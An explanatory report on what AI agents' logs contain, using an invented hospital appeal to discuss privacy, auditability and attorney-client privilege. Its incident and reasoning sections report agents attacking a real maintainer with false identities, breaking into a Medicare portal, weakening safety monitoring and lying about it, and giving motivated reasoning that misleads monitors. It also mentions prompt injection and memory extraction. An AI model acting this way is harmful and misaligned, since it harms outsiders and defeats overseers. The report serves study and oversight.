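# Privilege, medical privacy and the limits of logging what AI agents do

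## What an agent's log contains and who holds it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, email, databases or a web browser. An agent can look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer, whereas a chatbot would just answer the customer's question about the refund. The software that runs an agent usually saves a record as it works, because someone may later need to know what the agent did and who was answerable for it. That record can include nearly everything the agent read, and agents in offices read legal advice, medical histories and private correspondence. Rules on lawyers' confidentiality and on privacy limit what an organisation may do with such material, but a lawsuit can force the organisation to hand it over. American courts have made most of the rulings on records of AI use so far, and most of those rulings concern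 people's chats with AI tools, so applying them to agents' logs means extending them.

A log is any stored record of an agent's activity. The most complete kind is a transcript, which contains the instructions, the material the agent read, the model's written reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the outputs. A minimal log contains only action records, which are short structured records of which agent did what, when, to which object and on whose authority, without the content.

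*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties to an agent's run by authority: the user who asks for something, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants its permissions), the agent that plans the task, any sub-agents that take on parts of it, and the tools. The provider, usually a separate company, supplies the AI model. A run is a loop in which the deployer's software gives the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, and the software carries out the request and returns the result, which shapes the next step.

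### A hospital's appeal, entry by entry

The following example is invented. A hospital's billing office runs an agent on a commercial AI model. An insurer has refused to pay for a patient's lumbar MRI, a scan of the lower spine, because it sees no proof that the patient first tried six weeks of physiotherapy. A billing specialist tells the agent to appeal. The hospital's lawyers have meanwhile written a memo about this insurer's refusals, in which they advise on the arguments to use and prepare for a possible lawsuit. A transcript of the run would hold these entries, in this order:

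| No. | Layer | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions | The hospital's standing orders to the agent: its role, its tools, and a rule that a person must approve every filing |
| 2 | Request | The specialist's name, the time, the patient's record number and the order to appeal |
| 3 | Tool call | A query to the chart system for the patient's record |
| 4 | Result | The whole chart: back pain, physiotherapy dates, and also treatment for depression |
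| 5 | Retrieved documents | The insurer's coverage policy and the lawyers' memo, from a search of the hospital's shared drive |
| 6 | Written reasoning | A comparison of chart and memo, noting that the lawyers consider the physiotherapy dates weak and that the appeal should lead with nerve symptoms |
| 7 | Tool call | An email to the insurer: address, subject line, text and three pages of the chart |
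| 8 | Result | The insurer's reply, with a reviewer's name and a deadline |
| 9 | Memory | A note for future runs: stress nerve symptoms with this insurer; the lawyers advise against arguing over dates |
| 10 | Approval | The specialist's consent to the filing, with the time and the draft on screen |
| 11 | Tool call | The appeal as sent to the insurer's portal, with the member number and diagnosis |
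| 12 | Result | A confirmation number |
| 13 | Final output | Two sentences telling the specialist that the appeal is in |

An action record would reduce entry 11 to one line: at 14:32, the billing agent filed an appeal on a given claim, with the specialist's approval. A real log would probably have more than thirteen entries. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a typical run as having tens to a few hundred entries, with 64 for one representative database task.

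### What each layer reveals

The instructions show how the deployer set the agent up and what it prohibited. If the hospital and the insurer later argue over whether the agent overstepped, entry 1 is the nearest thing to a written mandate, and entry 2 names the person who started the work. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring, gives each layer its own field and attaches warnings to the sensitive ones. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that system instructions "may" contain sensitive information and that the messages into and out of the model are "likely" to contain it.

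Retrieved material makes up most of the log, and much of it is unnecessary. *Architecting HIPAA-compliant AI agents to safeguard health data with AWS*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a case similar to the hospital's from the insurer's side (HIPAA is the US health privacy law). A caseworker asks an agent to assess a request for a lumbar MRI. The eligibility tool returns the member's whole record, including social security number, address and claims history, and a search of the policy library returns a stray case note about someone else. AWS sells products to address this problem, but the mechanism is ordinary. Tools return what they were designed to return, and the log keeps it. The note on depression in entry 4 of the hospital's log gets there the same way, though it is irrelevant to a spinal scan.

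Written reasoning is the intermediate text that a model produces before it acts. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a logging package for agents that puts this text in a "cognitive" category, separate from operational and contextual entries. Reasoning is often the most revealing layer because it connects facts from different files. Nobody reading the chart alone would learn what the lawyers thought of the physiotherapy dates, but entry 6 gives the dates and the lawyers' view in one sentence. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often details that a task did not need appeared in each part of an agent system. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed such details to outside tools in 74% of cases, and its reasoning logs contained them in 85%. The eleven-point difference represents details that the model considered but kept out of its tool calls.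 The tested models date from 2024, and the percentages may well differ for current ones.

Tool calls carry content in their parameters. An email call, for example, has a recipient, a subject line, a body and a number of attachments. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) observes that the number of attachments identifies nobody, unlike the recipient and subject line. The body may contain anything. The five models that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested each sent unneeded sensitive data to a tool in between 62% and 86% of scenarios.

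Results can contain the words of outsiders, such as the insurer's reviewer in entry 8, who never agreed to appear in the hospital's log. They can also show where a run went wrong. Surapani and colleagues point out that a stranger can slip instructions to an agent through an inbox it reads.

The agent's memory persists after the run ends, so the note in entry 9 will carry part of the lawyers' advice into appeals for other patients, perhaps long after the transcript is gone. Memory is also easy to attack. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compared leaks through memory, document retrieval and tools, and found memory by far the worst, because an attacker can extract stored items with ordinary-looking prompts.

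An approval record shows who approved a draft, when, and which version they approved. It helps establish responsibility and reveals comparatively little about the patient, unless the log also saves the draft, which contains the patient's details.

An agent's final output usually contains less unneeded private information than the rest of its log, so it is a poor guide to what the rest contains. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent, then returned an unobjectionable appointment confirmation. In 62% of their healthcare runs, the final output leaked nothing, but messages between agents or their shared memory contained details the task did not need. They count any unnecessary internal sharing as a leak, which is a strict standard, and some of their scenarios included deliberate attacks.

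An agent's log also contains a few labels. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation and the data source. Labels and counts are mostly harmless, but row counts can sometimes identify a customer. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen ways of cleaning agents' logs on synthetic customer data. Under every method, an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer from row counts alone in 97 of 240 runs.

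### Why an agent's log holds more than a chat or a software log

A person typing into a chatbot chooses what to disclose, but an agent with access to a shared drive takes in whatever its search returns. The billing specialist in the example may never have known that the lawyers' memo was on the drive. The chat equivalent of this run would consist of entries 2 and 13.

In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) contrast traditional systems, whose program logic largely fixes their behaviour in advance, with agents, which depend on probabilistic models, changing sets of tools, memory and chains of reasoning. Ordinary software logs are brief because an engineer who knows the code can often reconstruct a failure from an error number and a timestamp. The explanation for an agent's bad action may be a single sentence in a document it read, so engineers have a sound reason to keep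 the document.

A log can also store the same document many times. Most agent software sends the model the accumulated history at each step, and OpenTelemetry's field for model inputs holds that history. Once the lawyers' memo enters the run at entry 5, a log that captures inputs will store it again with each later model call, unless the software trims it from the history. Deleting the memo from such a log therefore requires searching every later entry.

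OpenTelemetry advises software makers to leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of logs by default. It suggests that deployers with sensitive data keep content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only references in the log. Deployers can still switch content capture on, and they have the strongest reason to do so where mistakes matter most. If the log also has to resist tampering, they make it hard to alter or erase. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* points out that the most permanent part of the system then holds the data regulators care about most.

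### Where the copies settle

The deployer normally has the fullest set of logs. The hospital's own servers hold the transcript, and a long-term archive may well hold it too. AWS recommends masking patient details and then keeping the logs for six years in storage that not even an administrator can modify. The chart, the memo and the sent email also remain in the systems they came from, so most of the log duplicates records kept elsewhere.

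The model provider receives the content of every model call, since the model has to process it. What the provider keeps depends on the service. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. For agents it hosts, it keeps stored state until the customer deletes it. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic also keeps transcripts of hosted agents until the customer deletes them, but by default it does not keep conversations from ordinary calls to most of its models. Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement excludes hosted agents, so a hospital relying on it would have to run the agent's loop on its own systems and call the model at each step.

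Under zero data retention, a provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, subject to exceptions. Neither company offers it for hosted agents. Anthropic also requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models unless it expressly authorises otherwise. In a risk report quoted in Axios's *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it called the requirement essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. In September 2026, however, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system of customer-controlled storage was ready. Because these terms have been changing, a hospital would have to check its own contract. OpenAI is taking a similar approach. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier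 models* (2026) describes automated checks for misuse across related requests, with the content kept on infrastructure that the customer controls. A hospital with zero retention at the provider can therefore end up holding a new store of data itself.

Many deployers send their logs to a monitoring vendor, a company whose software displays runs and raises alerts. Once Anthropic has delivered an exported log to the vendor, the vendor holds it under its own retention and access rules, and Anthropic's promises no longer apply to it.

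The tools keep copies too. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that data sent to outside tools falls under those tools' own policies. In the hospital's case, the most important outside system belongs to the insurer, its opponent. The insurer already has the email, three pages of the chart and the appeal, regardless of what the hospital does with its own log.

Finally, the deployer or a hosted service may hold the agent's memory, which a routine purge of logs can easily miss. AWS's design strips identifiers from the memory before long-term storage and sets it to expire after 30 days. Stripping identifiers removes a patient's name but leaves lawyers' advice in place until the memory expires.

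### Evidence, confidence, liability

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant material. Each side can also compel outsiders, which may include a model provider or monitoring vendor that holds a copy of the log. Under attorney-client privilege, confidential communications between client and lawyer need not be disclosed if they were made to obtain or give legal advice. Work product is material prepared in anticipation of litigation, which the other side can obtain only in limited circumstances. The lawyers' memo may qualify for both protections.

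Protected health information, or PHI, is identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and other bodies under HIPAA, or by contractors on their behalf. The chart is PHI, and so are the passages from it that reappear in the reasoning, the email and the appeal. EU and UK law require data minimisation, which means that an organisation must limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule is similar but narrower.

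Entry 6 falls under nearly all of these. If the insurer later accuses the hospital of hiding the gap in the patient's physiotherapy, the agent's reasoning will be the best available evidence of why the appeal led with nerve symptoms. The entry also restates confidential legal advice, which the hospital's lawyers will want to withhold, and contains the patient's medical details, which the hospital must answer for if they leak. The risk of a leak lasts as long as the hospital keeps the entry, but deleting it once the hospital expects a lawsuit may breach its duties. To hand over a redacted version, someone would have to separate the advice from the medical facts in a sentence where a model combined them.

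## What overseers and investigators need a log to show

Suppose the insurer complains that the hospital's agent emailed it medical details that had nothing to do with the claim. An investigator would want to know what the agent sent, who authorised it, whether it broke a rule, which files it drew on and why it chose them. They would also want proof that nobody had edited the log since. Checking the agent's credentials would answer few of these questions. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request.

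| Question | Where the hospital's transcript has the answer | What action records alone would supply |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls and their results (entries 7, 8, 11 and 12) | The type, time and target of each action, without its text |
| On whose authority? | The specialist's request and approval (2 and 10) | The specialist's name |
| Under which rule? | The standing instructions (1) | Nothing, unless the record cites the rule |
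| With which data? | The chart, the coverage policy and the lawyers' memo (4 and 5) | At most, which files the agent opened |
| Why? | The written reasoning (6), read alongside those documents | Nothing |
| Has anyone altered the record? | No entry can prove this; the log needs separate protection, such as digital signatures | The same |

Overseers want the whole transcript mainly because nobody can tell beforehand which part an investigation will need. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. A rule that deleted transcripts after three months would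 have erased the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Stored transcripts can therefore support a finding that something probably did not happen elsewhere, which is hard to show any other way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also searched around 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it had missed after an incident of its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

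However, much of this material came from tests and training environments, where an agent deals with few real patients or legal clients, so keeping 481 million such transcripts intrudes less on privacy than keeping transcripts from a hospital would.

### What developers are asked to record

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international AI safety meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and it has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sets research priorities but is not binding. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

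Under the principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log reasoning traces that show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved material influenced its decisions. Deployers are responsible for protecting the log and making tampering evident. At the hospital, the principle would call for nearly all thirteen entries, including the sentence in which the model restated the lawyers' advice. The companion report also cites more cautious guidance in which Google recommends logging intermediate reasoning only where feasible, and warns that logs attract attackers because they contain sensitive parameters and user inputs.

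Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, approach the problem from the auditor's side. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether an agent complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. They argue that this requires five properties:

- Action recoverability: the log covers every action that matters to policy, with enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database query but omits its terms and results fails this test.
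- Lifecycle coverage: the log includes retries, refusals, approvals and hand-offs. An email that looks routine may be a second attempt, sent after a policy check blocked the first.
- Policy checkability: an auditor can decide mechanically, from the log, whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the log links each action to everyone in the chain behind it, from the user through any intermediate agents to the tool.
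- Evidence integrity: an auditor can trust that nobody has changed the log. The paper grades this from no protection at all to signed entries that an outsider can verify.

How much a log must contain depends on which rules its owner wants to check. An auditor applying a rule to a log can conclude that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log does not settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the auditor can only reach the third conclusion, however many other events the log covers. They concede that the result is not deep. To check the hospital's rule that a person must approve every filing, an auditor needs only the approval and the filing, matched by time and version. Checking a rule that the insurer may receive only what the claim requires takes the text of the email and the three pages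 of the chart.

None of the five properties requires an explanation of why the agent acted. Nian and colleagues want tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations on record, but say an audit does not need every internal state of the model. This differs from the Singapore principle, and the difference matters because written reasoning can reveal so much. They treat privacy as a limit on how organisations collect, keep and redact evidence, rather than as a sixth property.

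Their measurements show that good logging is feasible but uncommon. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects found 617 security flaws, 269 of them critical. The flaws are only indirect evidence about logging, based on the argument that an agent which accepts unchecked input is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. A more direct test used Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. However, each signed record included the call's full arguments and output, which may be a significant privacy risk. Aegis identified the immediate executor of an action more reliably than it identified the people and agents further up the chain.

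Reconstructing events is much less reliable without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's wording so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy in identifying the right agent was 21% to 25%. The method cannot show whether an agent followed policy, and cannot repair a record that someone has altered.

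### Three incidents

AISI's own incident is the best-documented test of how useful transcripts are to investigators. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a research system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system to monitor that evaluation as it ran. Staff then opened the transcript and found that the agent had tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and had used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

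The transcripts allowed AISI to establish the extent of the misconduct. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Because the transcripts included the instructions, AISI also discovered that it had misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. That explained only part of the behaviour, as agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were adequate.

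In August, AISI could not say when the agent, Mythos 5, had understood that it was dealing with real people. During the attack it had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the test. AISI (2026) returned to the question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used the stored transcript to rerun the incident. The researchers condensed the transcript up to the moment before the malicious submission, as is routine for long agent runs. They then added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection.

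After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with sixteen additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. These results make it hard to explain the July incident by missing information. The researchers could not have run this experiment from a list of actions, because they needed the text the model had been working from. They could not establish the cause. They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they had no access to its details.

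The inquiry also shows how investigators can handle a sensitive transcript. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic saw the unredacted version, and a larger group saw a redacted one. All the published results are based on the unredacted version. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

Much less is public about the second incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The portal contains non-sensitive statistics such as spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,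 Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says that officials do not believe the agent reached personal information "at this stage". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, describes three other government systems as only potentially compromised.

The victim of such a break-in may be able to tell from its own server logs which files an intruder opened. But whoever ran the agent holds the records of its instructions and reasoning, so the victim depends on that party to explain what the agent was trying to do, and to report the break-in at all. Albanese revealed the breach in September, three months after it happened, and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the company's slow disclosure. Some of the delay was on the government's side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces that part through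 emails and texts in Canberra, which no agent's log would contain.

In the third case, agents interfered with oversight itself. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI could establish what the agents had changed and that the denial was untrue, presumably from records of their actions. It suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Overseers evidently cannot rely on an agent's own account in place of a log, and they need to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it.

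### Auditing an agent for privacy

Logs create privacy risks, but they can also reveal that an agent is collecting or disclosing too much. The email to the insurer might look proper, and only the log would show that the agent had read about the patient's depression to write it.

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built AudAgent, a tool that compares what an agent does with what its privacy policy permits. Several language models first read the policy independently and vote on its meaning. The resulting table lists, for each type of data, the conditions for collecting it, the purposes for using it, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. While the agent works, a detector on the user's computer labels any sensitive data that passes in or out. The tool compares each use with the table and shows violations in a browser window. Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies contain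 no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as social security numbers. Many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process such data through outside tools. AudAgent can block these operations even where the agent's own policy would allow them.

AudAgent detects what an agent does with data but does not measure how much unneeded data it takes in. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It tested agents based on five models on 389 tasks, using working email, chat, calendar and other services filled with invented records. The tasks came with 1,175 facts that the agents were supposed to protect. With no safeguards, 79.2% of these facts appeared in material the agents read, and the agents disclosed at least one in 46.8% of tasks. The 79.2% figure is an imperfect measure of over-collection because a single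 email often contains both a fact the agent needs and one it should protect.

Wang and Zhang then added a second model as an auditor. After each batch of reading, it listed the facts the agent had taken in, along with each fact's source, subject, type, intended recipient and conditions for sharing. Before the agent sent anything, the auditor decided whether the agent could share each fact unchanged, only in general terms, or not at all.

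| Safeguard | Tasks with a disclosure | Protected facts the agents read | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 79.2% | 2.60 |
| Auditor asking whether each fact is necessary for the task | 19.7% | 75.5% | 2.59 |
| Auditor asking whether sharing each fact suits the recipient and purpose | 17.8% | 74.2% | 2.59 |

Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced disclosures only to 43.0%. The auditor reduced them far more, with almost no loss of helpfulness, but it barely reduced what the agents read. It therefore limits what outsiders receive but does little to keep the data out of the log. Even the best version of the auditor missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents had read. Three AI judges produced the disclosure and helpfulness scores, and no human has checked them.

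Both tools inspect content while the agent is working. Zheng and colleagues argue that logs read afterwards are not enough, because users need to intervene before the data leaves. A hospital could therefore run this kind of check and discard the content once the run ended. To notice that its agent opens the whole chart for every appeal, the hospital would need a lasting record, but a list of the files opened might be enough. Privacy auditing is a good reason to let overseers see everything an agent handles, but a weaker reason to store it all. The auditor's list of facts would also need protection, because it records who knows what about whom.

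### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning traces can reveal differences that records of actions miss. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, which Opus 5.5 did not, but only the reasoning showed why each model stopped. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. An overseer would want to know this because the obstacles might be absent next time.

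Such statements may not be fully reliable. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its restraint might not carry over to real work. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on text written by the models they were investigating, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify it, but they say they could not have understood the incident without it.

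The researchers' findings on Mythos 5 show why a model's reasoning is hard to trust. The model often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file did not show that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that the model favoured whichever conclusion let it finish the task.

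Reasoning of this kind can mislead monitors as well as investigators. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, Anthropic's own monitoring would probably have failed to flag Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions. Reasoning can also omit risks. Across the models the researchers tested, possible harm to real people or systems came up in the reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. An investigator who finds no mention of a risk cannot infer that the model had no information about it.

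A deployer may also have less to work with than AISI did in the October inquiry, which had access to the models' full reasoning. AISI's earlier technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), labels some of the reasoning it reproduces as summarised. A summary may omit the hesitation or rejected plan that an investigator is looking for, and it adds a second layer of machine-written text between the investigator and the event.

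In the hospital's case, then, entry 6 is good evidence that the model had the lawyers' view of the physiotherapy dates in its input when it planned the appeal. It is weaker evidence that this view caused the appeal to lead with nerve symptoms, because the model might have written the same appeal from the chart alone. A better test would be to repeat the run several times without the memo and compare the results. The hospital would need the instructions, the chart and the other retrieved documents as the model received them, along with the memo for comparison.

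## When attorney-client privilege covers an agent's log

The hospital could run that comparison on its own files. If the insurer sued, it would want the same files, and the hospital's lawyers would object that entry 5 contains their memo and entry 6 repeats part of it. Whoever claims attorney-client privilege must establish three elements, which *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) took from earlier case law. The material must be a communication between client and lawyer, the client must have intended to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must have been to obtain or give legal advice. Courts apply the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them.

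An agent's log as a whole would usually fail all three elements of privilege. Most of its entries are messages between pieces of software, not between a client and a lawyer. The model provider receives the content, and a monitoring vendor may too. The billing specialist started the run to get a claim paid, not to obtain legal advice. But a court can order a party to produce some parts of a document and let it withhold others, and the lawyers' memo met all three elements before the agent opened it.

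### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. Some of the information he typed in came from his lawyers. In November the FBI arrested him on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, rejected both claims on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. As far as he knew, no American court had decided the question before.

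Rakoff held that the claim failed on the first element alone, because Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using a cloud word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship. For legal advice, that relationship is with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

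On confidentiality, the judge relied on the privacy policy Heppner had accepted. Under that policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. The judge therefore concluded that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

Rakoff found the third element a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, but conceded that they had not told him to use it. Rakoff concluded that the question was whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but that does not make an unprivileged document privileged.

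The work-product claim failed because Rakoff understood the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Even if Heppner had prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation, his lawyers had not asked him to. They also conceded that the reports had affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a litigant's own preparations. Other courts have given more protection to litigants who prepare with AI, including a federal court in Michigan in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), a Texas court in June.

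Rakoff added that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. (In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf.) Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls the holding unremarkable and this remark the notable part. The remark is cautious, and it isn't binding because it wasn't needed to decide the case, but it draws on an established line of cases.

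### The lawyer's helpers

In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an accountant employed by a tax law firm refused to tell a grand jury what a client had told him. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Rakoff, compared him to an interpreter. A client who speaks no English can use an interpreter to talk to a lawyer without losing the privilege, and a lawyer may similarly need an accountant's help to understand a client's complicated accounts. The court required the helper to be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation between client and lawyer. The privilege does not apply when the client wants the accountant's own advice rather than the lawyer's.

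In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), the Second Circuit rejected such a privilege claim. A company said that its accounting firm had analysed a proposed restructuring to help the company's lawyer advise on it. But the firm was also the company's regular auditor and adviser, and the company had no paperwork from the time to show that this assignment was different. A company that uses one agent for both billing and legal work would face the same difficulty.

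Roth and Wexler's *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* collects later rulings, which vary in strictness. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, required a helper to be nearly indispensable or to serve a specialised purpose, and held that convenience was not enough. The Second Circuit refused to protect a conversation with an investment banker even though it had significantly helped a lawyer, but in 2020 it protected communications that included a consulting firm because the firm was "essential in interpreting large quantities of data". Agents do similar work for lawyers, but a consulting firm consists of people, who can owe a duty of confidence.

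### Criticism and defence of the ruling

Guo (2026) criticised the decision in *United States v. Heppner* on the Harvard Law Review's blog. As Roth and Wexler summarise her argument, Claude is a tool, and a client who uses it confidentially to prepare to talk to a lawyer is doing much the same as writing on a notepad. Courts have protected notes that clients made for their lawyers in Google Docs, even though Google Docs is not a lawyer.

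Roth and Wexler also think Rakoff was wrong on privilege, but for a different reason. They argue that a chatbot supplies expertise as well as storing the client's thoughts, so comparing it to a notepad would protect even pointless prompts. They say the court should have applied *Kovel*'s necessity test, which does not depend on who chose the helper. The *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings. Roth and Wexler conclude that Heppner should have had the chance to show that his chats were necessary to getting legal help, though they accept that he might still have lost.

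Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the ruling against Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company serving courts. McCormack and Klapper argue that Rakoff treated Claude as a person. They say that sharing a secret with a person is risky because the person may testify or choose to reveal it, and software can do neither. Langan and colleagues reply that a provider that trains on users' inputs also creates a small risk, since researchers have extracted passages of training text from commercial models. They add that systems with memory across sessions look more like a participant in a conversation. On work product, they point out that the phrase "by or at the behest of counsel" came from the Second Circuit, so a trial judge could not discard it.

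That last point works better as an explanation of Rakoff's ruling than as a justification for the rule. The argument about memory applies to agents because many of them carry notes from one run to the next. The danger depends on where those notes are stored. A note on the hospital's own servers doesn't reach outsiders, but a provider that trains on its customers' text could expose that text to strangers.

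### Facts and communications in a log

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court decided which employees can speak for a company as the client. Upjohn, a drug company, suspected its subsidiaries had bribed foreign officials. Its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad, and the tax authorities later demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior managers who would act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and protected the answers. Employees had given them to counsel on their superiors' orders, knowing the company needed legal advice.

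The Court also held that the privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them. A manager could refuse to reveal what he had told counsel about a payment, but he could not refuse to say whether he had made it. (In lawsuits under state law, the state's own privilege rules apply, and a few states, including Illinois, still use the narrower test based on senior managers.)

This distinction leaves most of an agent's tool calls unprotected. The billing agent filed an appeal at 14:32, and the hospital could not make that fact privileged by discussing it with lawyers or sending them the log. But a call's parameters can reveal legal advice. If the agent had searched the chart for "evidence against counsel's view that the physiotherapy dates are weak", the search terms would disclose what counsel thought. The table applies the distinction to the invented run.

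| Entries | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, request and approval (1, 2, 10) | Unprotected | They concern ordinary billing work |
| Chart (4) and coverage policy (5) | Unprotected by this privilege | Neither is a communication with a lawyer, though health privacy law covers the chart |
| Lawyers' memo (5) | Protected | It gives a client legal advice, provided the hospital kept it confidential |
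| Written reasoning (6) | Partly protected | It mixes legal advice with medical facts and a plan for the appeal |
| Tool calls and their results (3, 7, 8, 11, 12) | Mostly unprotected | They record actions, and the insurer already has the messages it received |
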